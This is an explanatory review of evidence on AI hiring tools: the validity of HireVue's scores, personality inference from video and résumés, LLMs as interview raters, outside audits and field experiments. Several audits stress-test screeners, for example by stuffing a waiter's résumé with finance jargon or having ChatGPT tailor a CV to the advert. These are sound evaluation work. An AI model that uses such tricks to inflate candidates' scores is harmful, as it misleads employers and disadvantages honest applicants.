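HireVue's scores for different competencies seem to measure largely the same thing. They correlated with each other at an average of 0.58, not much lower than the 0.66 correlation between the software's score and the human raters' score for the same competency. If the 15 scores reflected clearly separate traits, the correlation between different competencies would be far lower. HireVue's clients analyse a job to decide which competencies to score, which makes sense only if the scores measure different things.

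The true correlation between competency scores is probably higher than 0.58, because noise in each score lowers the measured figure. Dividing 0.58 by the retest reliability of 0.72 gives a rough estimate of 0.81 for the correlation between the stable parts of two scores, which means they share about two-thirds of their stable variation. Communication overlaps most with the other competencies, at a correlation of 0.74, which is higher than its agreement with human ratings of communication.

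This matters to a recruiter looking at a candidate's profile. Suppose the profile puts the candidate higher on adaptability than on dependability. The reliability of the gap between two scores is:

(average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation) = (0.72 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.33

About two-thirds of the variation in such gaps is therefore noise, so a recruiter who passes over a candidate for being "adaptable but not dependable" is mostly reacting to chance.

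The results at the five employers also fit the idea that competency scores reflect a general impression. A single competency predicted insurance sales at 0.27, while averages of five competencies predicted other outcomes at 0.23 and 0.26. Adding competencies did not obviously improve prediction, though the comparison is loose because the employers and outcomes differed.

The comparison of 0.66 with 0.58 slightly understates how well the software separates traits, because noise in the human ratings lowers the 0.66. Human interviewers also struggle to separate traits. Liff and colleagues cite a study in which an interviewer's ratings of different traits resembled each other more than two interviewers' ratings of the same trait did. A general impression can be useful, because someone who gives clear and relevant answers may well be good with customers. But the evidence supports the overall score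 much better than it supports the 15 labels.

### Facial analysis and custom models

The 0.24 figure comes from models that analysed text and were trained on human ratings. Until March 2020, HireVue's product also analysed facial expressions, so these results can't show that the earlier version worked. Liff and colleagues write that a substantial body of evidence on facial and vocal measures is needed before anyone uses them in hiring. Campion, who defends machine learning in hiring, also finds that facial and vocal cues have added little to prediction in research so far.

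The study's results can't be assumed to hold for custom models either. A custom model learns from one employer's best staff instead of imitating trained raters, so it has a different target, and it usually has data from far fewer people. Liff and colleagues leave the comparison between the two kinds of model to future research.

Most of the correlations with job outcomes in HireVue's 2021 white paper are higher than any in the 2024 study. But the 2024 study gives far more detail, so 0.24 is the better planning figure for an employer that has to pick one for HireVue's text-based interviews.

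### Personality from mock interviews

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, working at four American universities with public funding, recorded 1,073 mock interviews with two groups of students and one of paid online workers for *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021). They trained software to use information that included the face and voice to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

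The researchers built two sets of models. One set learned from the participants' own answers to a personality questionnaire, and the other from ratings by people who had watched the videos. The paper calls these raters interviewers, although they never met the participants. The researchers then applied each model to the other groups, which had answered different questions, and to 99 students who did the interview twice.

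| What the models learned from | Agreement with those ratings, same group | Agreement, other groups | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers' ratings | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Participants' own ratings | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The measure in the second row is more reliable than it is valid. The models gave people moderately similar scores on both occasions, but those scores were almost unrelated to how the people described themselves.

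People's ratings of themselves correlated with interviewers' ratings at only 0.09 for conscientiousness and 0.33 for extraversion. Like the interviewers, the software had a few minutes of someone talking, so it could learn how a person comes across much more easily than how that person behaves the rest of the time. A vendor that trains on interviewers' ratings gets more consistent results, but its product then measures first impressions.

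The averages also hide big differences between traits. For extraversion, the models trained on interviewers' ratings agreed with interviewers in other groups at 0.64. People who spoke more, louder and faster got higher extraversion scores in all three groups. For emotional stability, retest reliability was only 0.23. When the researchers scored one interview with a model trained on one group and the repeat interview with a model trained on another, the two scores correlated at just 0.05. A candidate's emotional stability score therefore depended almost entirely on the occasion and on which group's interviews were used to train the model.

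Facial movements and head position carried 28% of the weight in the extraversion models and 9% in the conscientiousness models. As with HireVue's figures, these weights don't measure how much the features added to accuracy, and Hickman and colleagues did not report how well the models would have performed without them.

The study has no data on job performance. As a first step, the researchers compared the scores with students' grades. The correlations with high-school grades reached 0.22 at most. Students had earned those grades before the interview and reported them from memory, so this comparison does not test whether the scores predict later performance. Current college grades would be a somewhat better test, but their correlations with the scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, and none were statistically significant. Liff and colleagues nevertheless describe the software as predictive of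 college grades.

Hickman and colleagues think such software may validly measure some traits, especially those that show in conversation, but they say employers need evidence about job performance or turnover before using it to select people.

### Language models as interview raters

Large language models could make much of this training unnecessary. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions, which they answered by typing. Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, then scored the answers for the Big Five traits. The model had written instructions and a rating scale but no examples of scored answers. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the working adults, about as well as HireVue's models did after learning from thousands of rated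 answers.

Llama's scores were less useful for predicting job performance, adding nothing significant to what a personality questionnaire already predicted. However, the researchers measured performance by asking participants to rate themselves on statements such as "I am very competent at what I do." This gives the questionnaire an advantage, because people who describe themselves favourably on one form tend to do so on another. Supervisors' ratings would have been a fairer measure.

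Llama's scores improved predictions of how often people said they helped colleagues or did extra work, accounting for a further 4% to 8% of the variation for some traits. Sylvara and colleagues made 120 such comparisons, counting every combination of trait, outcome, group and scoring method. Chance alone would make about six look significant. More than twice that many did, so some of the improvements are probably real, but any single one could be due to chance.

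Candidates also gave the chatbot short answers, typing an average of 48 words for each. People who answered the same questions in earlier face-to-face interviews spoke an average of 166. A vendor that replaces spoken interviews with typed ones may lose information before the scoring starts.

Couvillion's (2025) doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, reports more favourable results. Couvillion trained conventional models on 636 employees and tested them on 103 others, who were taking part-time business courses in China. Language models scored the same 103 people, and their scores improved prediction of the outcome more than the conventional models' scores did. The university has embargoed the dissertation until December 2030, and the public abstract does not include the outcome measured or the size of the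 advantage.

Newer models have reliability problems. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) audits nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, using 4,600 ratings of interview answers. The models rated answers on a five-point scale, but their ratings bunched so tightly that the scale had only about two effective levels. Repeated ratings of the same answer were also unreliable. Two levels are too few to rank thousands of applicants, and using so few reduces accuracy. Splitting a continuous score into two equal halves lowers its correlation with any other measure by about a fifth, so a correlation of 0.24 would fall to 0.19.

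Some other studies use the language of job performance but measure something else. The subtitle of *Better job application systems* (2025) includes "assessing measures of job performance", but the prototype estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews. Even if it matched a mental-ability test perfectly, it would predict performance only as well as the test does, and in recent studies those tests have an average correlation with performance of 0.16 before correction. Castleman and colleagues assess "criterion validity" by whether language models pick the better of two résumés. They found that the models made more mistakes when the résumés were nearly alike, and they suspect that such close comparisons are common in real hiring.

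### The defence of machine learning in hiring

Campion makes the fullest case that these methods meet professional standards. Campion counts nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016 and argues that the software scores applications and interviews as well as trained people do, is about as reliable as other selection methods, and does not widen the gaps in selection rates between demographic groups. An employer can inspect a model's inputs and the weight given to each, but cannot do the same with a manager's intuition. In one early case, automated scoring saved an employer $200,000 a year.

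Much of this evidence concerns agreement with people. The examples in Campion's summary of the research divide up as follows:

| What the software scored | Compared with human ratings or other tests | Compared with job performance or turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications and past experience | Yes | Yes, including for schoolteachers |
| Answers to assessment questions and exercises | Yes | Yes, for managers, technical professionals and warehouse workers |
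| Recorded interviews | Yes | Yes, in HireVue's five samples |
| Personality traits | Yes | No |

Only four of the publications in that summary examined performance or turnover, although some contain several studies. One is HireVue's, and another, by Koenig and colleagues (2023), covers several types of assessment. In one of their studies, software scored spoken answers to a job simulation at least as reliably as people did and improved the prediction. In another, a single model predicted both productivity and turnover. These results cover more kinds of work than HireVue's, which come from call centres. They show what the method can do, but because they come from different tools, they don't validate any particular product.

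Software's agreement with raters puts only loose limits on how well it predicts job performance. Suppose the raters' scores correlate with job performance at 0.32 and the software agrees with the raters at 0.66. The software's own validity could be anything from −0.50 to 0.92. The low end is unlikely, because the software would have to be badly wrong whenever it disagreed with the raters. If its disagreements are random, its validity is 0.66 × 0.32, or 0.21. HireVue's validity of 0.24 is close to that, but the company needed performance data from five employers to establish it.

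Campion concludes that machine learning predicts performance as well as or better than existing hiring procedures. This is true of mental-ability tests, judging by their recent uncorrected average correlation of 0.16, but not of structured interviews scored by people, at least for HireVue's software, which trails them by 0.08 in the authors' own comparison. Most employers don't run their interviews that carefully, though, and the software may well predict performance better than an informal chat does.

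Campion also argues that software treats every candidate exactly the same way. This is true of models like HireVue's, which always give the same transcript the same score, but much less true of large language models, going by the 2026 audit. A vendor that has switched from such a model to a large language model can't rely on the older evidence of consistency and needs to check validity again too.

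Campion's summary includes no examples of game-based tools. The interview studies can't show whether game scores predict job performance, because they concern what candidates say, which isn't part of a game score. Pymetrics could provide some of this evidence by publishing the results of its follow-up checks on new hires for every client.

Liff and colleagues presented parts of their work at a conference in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applicants can now have a chatbot write a fluent answer about coping with a stressful day at work, then read it to the camera. Campion lists the effect on validity as an open question. HireVue's models may be especially affected because they score only the words.

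## Outside tests that changed the candidate's input

Checking whether a tool predicts job performance requires an employer's records, which outsiders seldom have. But anyone can buy a subscription, submit the same candidate twice with one small change, and compare the scores. If a change unrelated to the job alters the score, the tool is unreliable, which limits how well it can predict performance.

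### Why an unstable score can't predict well

Standard test theory treats a score as the sum of a stable part, which would be the same on every occasion, and noise. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from the stable part. The earlier formula for the ceiling on validity follows in three steps:

1. The noise in a screening score is random, so it has no relation to a supervisor's rating, and the noise in the rating has no relation to the score. Only the stable parts can correlate.
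2. Noise still widens the spread of both measures, which dilutes the correlation. The observed coefficient equals the correlation between the stable parts multiplied by √(reliability of the score × reliability of the rating).
3. The stable parts can't correlate at more than 1, so the square root is the highest validity coefficient the tool can reach.

If a score has a reliability of 0.50 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the highest correlation they can show is √(0.50 × 0.52) = 0.51. Real tools fall well below this maximum because no single trait determines how well people work. If the stable parts of the score and the ratings correlate at 0.3, the employer will observe a correlation of about 0.15. With a perfectly reliable score for the same trait, it would be 0.22. For the employer in the earlier example, who hires 100 of 500 applicants, the noise in the score leads to between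 three and four fewer successful hires.

An outside test can show that a tool's scores are too unstable to predict job performance well, but a tool that passes may still be useless. Height, for example, is a stable measure but can be a poor guide to performance. HireVue's retest correlation of 0.72 is high enough that its scores could predict performance well, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Personality scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles

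In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both score candidates on DiSC, which has four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. The DiSC website advises against using DiSC to screen job applicants. Humantic AI advertised an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal advertised 80%, with little or no explanation of how they had measured it.

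The researchers, most of them at New York University, recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40. Of these, 89 supplied a résumé, 92 a LinkedIn address and 32 a Twitter account. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the team spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and scored the same people repeatedly, changing one thing at a time as far as possible. It then compared each pair of results by calculating their rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the order. A standard textbook recommends at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

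| What changed | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | 0.08 to 0.69 | Not tested |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.18 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Nothing, scored again at once | Above 0.95 | Identical |
| Nothing, scored again after 31 days | 0.96 to 1.00 | Identical |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

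(Each range runs from the least stable trait to the most stable.)

Crystal gave the same scores each time it received the same text, but its scores changed when the researchers submitted a résumé as a PDF instead of plain text. With a correlation of 0.82 between the two formats, an employer who shortlisted the top fifth of applicants on dominance would see about a third of the shortlist change with the file format. The cause is somewhat uncertain because the team scored the PDFs about four months before the text files, and Crystal might have updated its software in between. Rhea and colleagues consider that unlikely because the text scores didn't change during April 2021, but one stable month can't rule out an earlier update.

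The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles doesn't have this problem for Crystal, because the team scored both on the same day. Dominance had the lowest correlation, 0.23. At that level, about 30 of every 100 people in the top fifth on their résumés would also be in the top fifth on their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 20 by chance. The range in the table is too favourable for Humantic AI, because many of the résumés contained a LinkedIn address that the software could follow. Among the 27 people whose résumés had no such address, correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

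Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is a valid test of personality. That seems right, because a person has one personality, and if two documents about the same person give nearly unrelated readings, at least one set of readings is mostly wrong. The conclusion is weaker for job performance, which the audit didn't measure. If an employer accepted only PDF résumés, the format and source wouldn't vary, and the scores might still predict performance to some extent. But both vendors let clients rank candidates scored from résumés against candidates scored from LinkedIn, and that ranking partly reflects which document each person supplied.

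The drop in correlation over 7 to 10 months is harder to interpret. The participants were 26 years old on average, and some had presumably changed jobs and rewritten their profiles. A new job is information about a candidate, but it is little evidence that their personality has changed. The vendors may also have changed their software in that time.

### Scores from somebody else's profile

Adding a LinkedIn address changed Humantic AI's results so much because the software followed the link and used the LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé. When a document contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, the software stored the two as a pair and then gave the same personality profile to any later document with that email address. Rhea and colleagues confirmed this by submitting pages that were blank except for an email address. The software returned names, photographs and employment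 histories that it could only have taken from LinkedIn.

Humantic AI sometimes linked one person's details to another person's profile. It connected the email address of a referee listed on one participant's résumé to the participant's LinkedIn profile. If that referee later applied for a job through the same software, the employer could receive a personality profile of someone else. When the team entered celebrities' Twitter accounts, the software linked a pop star to a software engineer of the same name. The paper's abstract describes the links as "often incorrect", but the paper reports individual cases and gives no error rate, so its evidence does not show that errors were frequent.

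Information also passed from the résumé to the LinkedIn score. After the researchers submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the score for the LinkedIn profile linked to it changed. Humantic AI offered an opt-out form, but in the team's tests the software continued to produce profiles of people who had used it.

Repeating a test won't reveal an error like this, because a wrongly linked candidate would get another person's score, and that score would be much the same each time. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and models. Their results apply to the products sold in 2020 and 2021, and either company may have fixed these faults since.

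### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, scores candidates on the Big Five personality traits from recorded video. In early 2021, journalists at the public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting tested whether a candidate's appearance and surroundings affected those scores. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated a Black woman less agreeable and more neurotic when the journalists darkened the picture. It rated a man much more conscientious and less neurotic when he had a bookshelf or some art behind him. Changes to the sound had little effect.

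Retorio replied that such things influence an ordinary job interview too. This is probably true, but employers often buy the software to avoid that influence. Mark Gray, a Retorio user at a Danish property company, said he had introduced AI interviews to reduce bias from managers' small talk. Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's co-founder, said he didn't know the details of the journalists' methods and that the product assists recruiters instead of filtering candidates automatically. Recruiters who give the score little weight will do less harm when it is wrong, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

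The Bavarian test involved only a few people, and Inverse reports the direction of each change but not its size. To judge the size, a reader would also need to know how much the scores vary when someone submits the same video twice. The actress's results are the least certain, because if she recorded a new take for each outfit, small differences in her delivery could explain part of the change. Changing the background or brightness is a better test, since an editor can do either without altering the performance.

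### An English test answered in German

In 2021, the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Sheridan Wall tested a change that should have led to a very low score. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, they advertised an invented job as an office administrator and researcher on two platforms, myInterview and Curious Thing. Schellmann, who also worked on the Humantic AI and Crystal audit, applied for the job.

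Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and, when she answered normally, scored her competence in English at 8.5 out of 9. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud in German from the Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9. She repeated the German interview and got 6 again, although she had spoken no English in either one.

On myInterview she read out the same German article. The software produced a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. It transcribed the German as meaningless strings of English words. Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with myInterview, said the software had taken her personality from her voice, not from what she said. That would explain the score but make it harder to defend, because employers who choose interview questions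 reasonably expect the answers to count. Fred Oswald, an organisational psychologist at Rice University, said that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality.

Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder, said that nobody had tested the system in German before and that the result was valuable data. This defence has some merit, because real applicants for an English-speaking job answer in English, and the software might rank them sensibly even if it fails on input its developers never considered. The software also lowered Schellmann's score by 2.5 points when she spoke German. But a measure of English shouldn't give two-thirds of the marks to answers containing no English, and a basic language check would have let the software withhold a score.

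A test with one candidate can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a product always recognises English, but it can't show how often the product misjudges ordinary applicants. Journalists also look for dramatic failures, and they probably wouldn't have written an article about a test that turned up nothing.

### Ten identical applications

Language models have made this kind of test more relevant, since many can answer the same question differently each time. *Humanless Resources?*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the group's tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, using free trials in January and February 2026. Two staff members wrote CVs based on their real careers, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The group created ten identical adverts for each job and sent the same CV to all ten.

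Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, rating the technologist a 28% match in eight cases out of ten. In a second round, Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officer CVs scored below that, but the software left them uncategorised instead of rejecting them. It also rejected only some of the technologist CVs that had scored 2.83.

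The range of scores for one CV shows how noisy the scoring is, but reliability also depends on how much the applicants differ. Ten draws from a bell curve usually span about three standard deviations, so Talenteria's range of 1.73 points suggests noise with a standard deviation of about 0.56. The table applies that figure to two imaginary groups of applicants, one with very mixed abilities and one with similar abilities.

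| Spread of the applicants' stable scores | Reliability of one score | Reliability of an average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 points | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The same software could thus be adequate for rejecting hopeless applications but poor at choosing between good ones. Scoring each CV several times and averaging the results is an easy way to reduce random errors, which tend to cancel, but it does not reduce errors that the software makes every time.

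Privacy International also tested Talenteria's AI interviewer in 16 sessions with scripted answers. For the legal officer, the same script earned between 4.9 and 6.0 out of 10. However, these sessions were less alike than the CVs. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the interviewer made up its own follow-up questions, and the testers answered all of them by promising to get back to it later. In some sessions it repeated a question or stalled. Some of the variation in scores may therefore come from what the software asked rather than how it marked the answers.

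Manatal didn't respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scores may vary somewhat and said that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It added that recruiters can now override a score and that the product draws more specific criteria from each job description. The comparison with people is fair, but Talenteria also argues that its software applies the same criteria to every candidate, and candidates get little benefit from that if the same document can score 5.5 or 7.23.

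### CVs written by ChatGPT

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV for each of the two staff members, and both platforms scored these versions higher than the originals. Talenteria gave the ChatGPT version of the technologist's CV at least 4.4, while the version the staff member wrote never scored above 3.3. On Manatal, the ChatGPT version was a 55% match in some submissions and a 78% match in others, compared with 28% for most of the originals. The ChatGPT CVs didn't name the candidates' universities or employers, and one had an unfilled placeholder in square brackets instead of the technologist's degree.

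The test can't show that language models favour their own writing, because the two versions of the CV differed in how closely they matched the job advert as well as in who wrote them. The staff members' own CVs were bare lists of education and jobs, while ChatGPT received the whole advert and wrote the CV around it. Talenteria's explanation is that a closely tailored CV contains more matching terms, whoever writes it. To separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of authorship, the testers would need to have a person tailor a CV to the advert as closely as ChatGPT did, or have ChatGPT rephrase the plain CV without seeing the advert.

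Even if Talenteria's explanation is right, the result counts against the scores' validity, because the candidates' qualifications were the same in both versions of the CV and the higher-scoring version contained less information about them. An employer using these scores would partly be selecting people who know to paste the job advert into a chatbot.

Talenteria's knockout questions, which disqualify anyone who gives an unsatisfactory answer, also relied on literal matching. Privacy International asked which programming languages the candidate knew and entered five as the expected answer. The candidate named three of the five, plus Rust and SQL, and was rated one star out of four and "No match". Talenteria says these questions suit strict requirements such as a work permit or a licence. The set-up page in the free trial didn't explain this, although the company says customers normally get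 training.

Another of the group's examples is less convincing. When the testers added a language requirement to the legal officer's job on Manatal, the match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CVs listed no language qualifications. But any one of six languages, including English, met the requirement, and a CV written in English is reasonable evidence that the candidate knows English.

### The waiter who scored 92

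In an audit by Kevin Webster, an independent researcher, an AI gave a fictitious waiter 92 out of 100 for a finance director's job. Webster described the result in ERE's *AI Gave a Waiter a 92% Score for a Finance Director Job* (2025). The résumé deliberately included many financial terms in ways that showed no finance experience, such as serving drinks to people who were discussing working capital.

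Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 models in the free versions of eight chatbots. The models were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral's Medium 3 and Magistral, Perplexity's Sonar, and two modes of Microsoft's Copilot. None is a hiring product. Webster told each model to act as an experienced recruiter and rate a résumé from 1 to 100, starting a new chat every time.

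One test used three résumés, from a finance manager, a human-resources manager and a call-centre manager who wanted a senior job in fraud prevention. Webster submitted each résumé for all three jobs to see whether the models noticed a mismatch. Another test used two résumés for the waiter, one plain and one with the financial jargon. GPT-4o and Grok 3 were at opposite extremes:

| Résumé and job | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
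|---|---|---|
| Human-resources manager, for a job in human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre manager, for the same job | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager, for the same job | 24 | 89 |
| Waiter with financial jargon, for finance director | 9 | 92 |

Grok 3 gave the plain version of the waiter's résumé 15, so it could recognise an unsuitable candidate when the résumé had no jargon. Magistral similarly gave the plain version 10 and the version with jargon 89.5. The jargon made no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o identified the résumé as a joke. The headline about the waiter is therefore accurate for one model and misleading about the rest, since the jargon did not affect several tools that any manager could use for free.

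Webster's mismatch test measures how much of the variation in a model's ratings depends on whether the résumé and the job belong together. The share was 79% for GPT-4o and zero for Grok 3. The test is cruder than it looks, because the call-centre manager was underqualified by design even for the fraud job. A good judge would mark that pairing down too, and so would score below 100%.

The audit also tested consistency by submitting the same résumés in three separate rounds. Ten of the 13 models had a reliability of at least 0.75, and three reached 0.90. Grok 3's reliability was only 0.08, even though its rating of each résumé barely changed between rounds. It also gave similar ratings to different résumés, so the small differences between them were mostly noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the underqualified résumé varied more than any other model's, but its reliability still exceeded 0.90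 because it rated good candidates so much higher than bad ones.

These figures probably overstate the models' reliability. Three human recruiters gave Webster's three résumés average marks of 76, 55 and 33, a far wider gap than an employer would find among the last ten people on a shortlist. As in the Talenteria example, the same amount of noise matters more when the candidates are alike.

Grok 3's results also show why a check for demographic differences can't replace a test of competence. The model rated the finance résumé the same whatever name was on it. Webster calls this apparent fairness an "illusion of neutrality", because a model that barely distinguishes between candidates will show little difference between groups.

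### Results for last year's model

Every model in Webster's audit dates from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Privacy International tested Talenteria when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, and the company has since moved to the GPT-5 family. The keyword trick is probably the finding least likely to hold for newer models, since it already failed on good models in 2025. Inconsistency may last longer. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, the 2026 audit of nine models as interview raters, found that repeated ratings of the same answer were still unreliable.

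Changing the model can change a candidate's score. In Webster's audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although both are Google models and received the same instructions. Talenteria says it releases a new version of its product about once a month, sometimes with a different model. If an update arrives while a job is open, people who apply before and after it may be scored by different standards, even though the recruiter will see them in one list.

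An employer can avoid comparing scores from different versions by asking the vendor to keep one version for the whole hiring round, or by rescoring everyone after an update. The employer can also repeat most of these tests in an afternoon. Webster has published the résumés, and submitting one of them ten times needs no statistical training. A vendor could run the same repeat test before each release and publish the spread of scores with the version number.

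## What happened when employers used the tools

Employers mainly want to know whether a screening tool helps them hire better employees than they would have hired without it. That depends partly on the tool's validity coefficient, but also on how well the employer was choosing before, whether recruiters follow the scores, and how many applicants are willing to complete the process. A handful of studies have followed real applicants closely enough to help answer the question.

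In some of these studies, the software scored applicants. In others, it conducted the interview and people judged the applicants. The studies also measured different outcomes, such as whether applicants passed an interview, accepted an offer or stayed for a year. These outcomes don't directly measure job performance. Passing an interview shows that an applicant impressed the interviewers, someone who accepts an offer may simply lack a better one, and someone who stays a year may still be mediocre at the job.

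### A job test at 15 companies

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that bought the same vendor's test for one type of low-skilled service job. The paper doesn't name the vendor or the job, which it describes only as similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The vendor's algorithm weighted the answers by how well they had predicted performance in the past and rated each applicant green (48% of them), yellow (32%) or red (20%). Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

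The companies introduced the test at different branches at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it, adjusting for lasting differences between branches and for the month of hire. Their data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began.

People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because workers spend their first weeks in paid training and many leave soon afterwards. Half of those who had already left had stayed 99 days or less. The test also raised the share of new hires who lasted six months by 6 percentage points and the share who lasted a year by 7.5 points. The economists David Autor and David Scarborough had earlier found that a job test in retail increased length of stay by 12%. By their measure, which counts only people who have left, the increase at the 15 companies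 was 14%.

Nobody assigned the test at random, so some of the gain could come from other changes companies made at the same time. The vendor knew of no such changes but admitted it might not have heard about them. The researchers also compared branches of the same company within the same year, which removes the effect of any change a company made everywhere at once, and they still found the gain. But companies that expect to gain from a test are more likely to buy one, so others might gain less.

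Six of the companies recorded output per hour, for 62,427 workers in total. Output was about 7% of a standard deviation higher with testing, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. An employer could therefore expect this test to reduce turnover but not to make its staff noticeably faster.

### Managers who overruled the test

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at what happened when managers overrode the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If they had been using good information that the ratings missed, such as a strong impression from an interview, managers who made more exceptions should have hired better staff.

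Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with staff who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time than those of other managers at the same branch who had similar applicants. The test also helped less at branches that made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a branch with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a branch with a rate one standard deviation higher.

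Some exceptions may not have been managers overruling the test. The data don't show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often, and got similar results. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens in this position stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

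Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. HireVue similarly used to tell recruiters that in most disagreements with its software, the model is right. The study gives that advice some support in one setting, but the test was another company's questionnaire and the jobs were simple ones that people do alone. The managers also did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A head of engineering who interviews a future colleague may know things that no questionnaire covers.

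### A randomised test of résumé screening

The most direct comparison of software with human screeners is a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes how the company trained its own model on several hundred thousand applications from four years of past hiring to predict from a résumé who would get a job offer. The model used education, work history, listed skills and the words in the résumé, all of which a recruiter could also see.

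About 40,000 people applied during the experiment. The model gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Recruiters left to themselves interviewed about half of the candidates that the model liked, and another fifth or so withdrew. The remaining 30% are the informative ones, because the model wanted to interview them and the recruiters did not. Nobody can identify all of them individually in the group that got automatic interviews, but their results can be worked out by comparing the two groups:

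1. With about 400 people in each group, automatic interviews led to roughly 120 extra interviews (30% of 400).
2. If the group with automatic interviews also had 44 more people who passed, those 44 must have come from the 120 extra interviews.
3. The pass rate among candidates whom the recruiters would have rejected is then 44 ÷ 120, or 37%, which is the rate Cowgill reports.

The candidates whom the recruiters would have turned away did better than those on whom the recruiters and the model agreed:

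| Outcome | Result for candidates only the model wanted |
|---|---|
| Passing the interviews and getting an offer | 14% more likely |
| Accepting the offer | 15% to 18% more likely |
| Showing signs of a competing offer | 12% less likely |
| Code written or deleted per day, once hired | 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more |

The first result is the best supported, but it measures interviewers' opinions, which the company had trained the model to predict. The second is useful to an employer that struggles to fill jobs, but the third suggests that it may reflect these candidates' having fewer alternatives rather than their ability.

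Only the last row is about performance on the job. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may need fewer of them to solve a problem, although the company's code reviews limit padding. The sample is also small. If 87% of the 44 successful candidates accepted, as Cowgill reports, the model added only about 38 hires. An average over so few people has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the true gain in productivity could be close to zero or much larger than the estimate.

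The paper is an unfinished draft from March 2020, with placeholders for some of the figures, and Cowgill (2023) still listed it as a working paper. The study's design is excellent, but the exact numbers are less reliable than they would be in a published article.

Cowgill also tested whether recruiters and software work better together. Recruiters who judged candidates independently agreed with the model on 60% of those who hadn't withdrawn. When told first that the model had approved a candidate, they agreed 85% of the time. Their ratings of these candidates on a five-point scale added nothing to the model's prediction of who would pass. They gave those ratings after seeing the model's decision, so this is weak evidence about what they could have contributed alone. It does suggest that a company can't rely on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes if they see its decision first.

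A much simpler formula with only a few inputs could have delivered 70% to 90% of the benefit. The recruiters' main problem was that they gave the wrong weight to a few ordinary facts, such as whether a candidate had attended an elite college or had a referral. The company needed the complex model to find the right weights, but it might have been able to use the simpler formula after that.

### Learning about unfamiliar candidates

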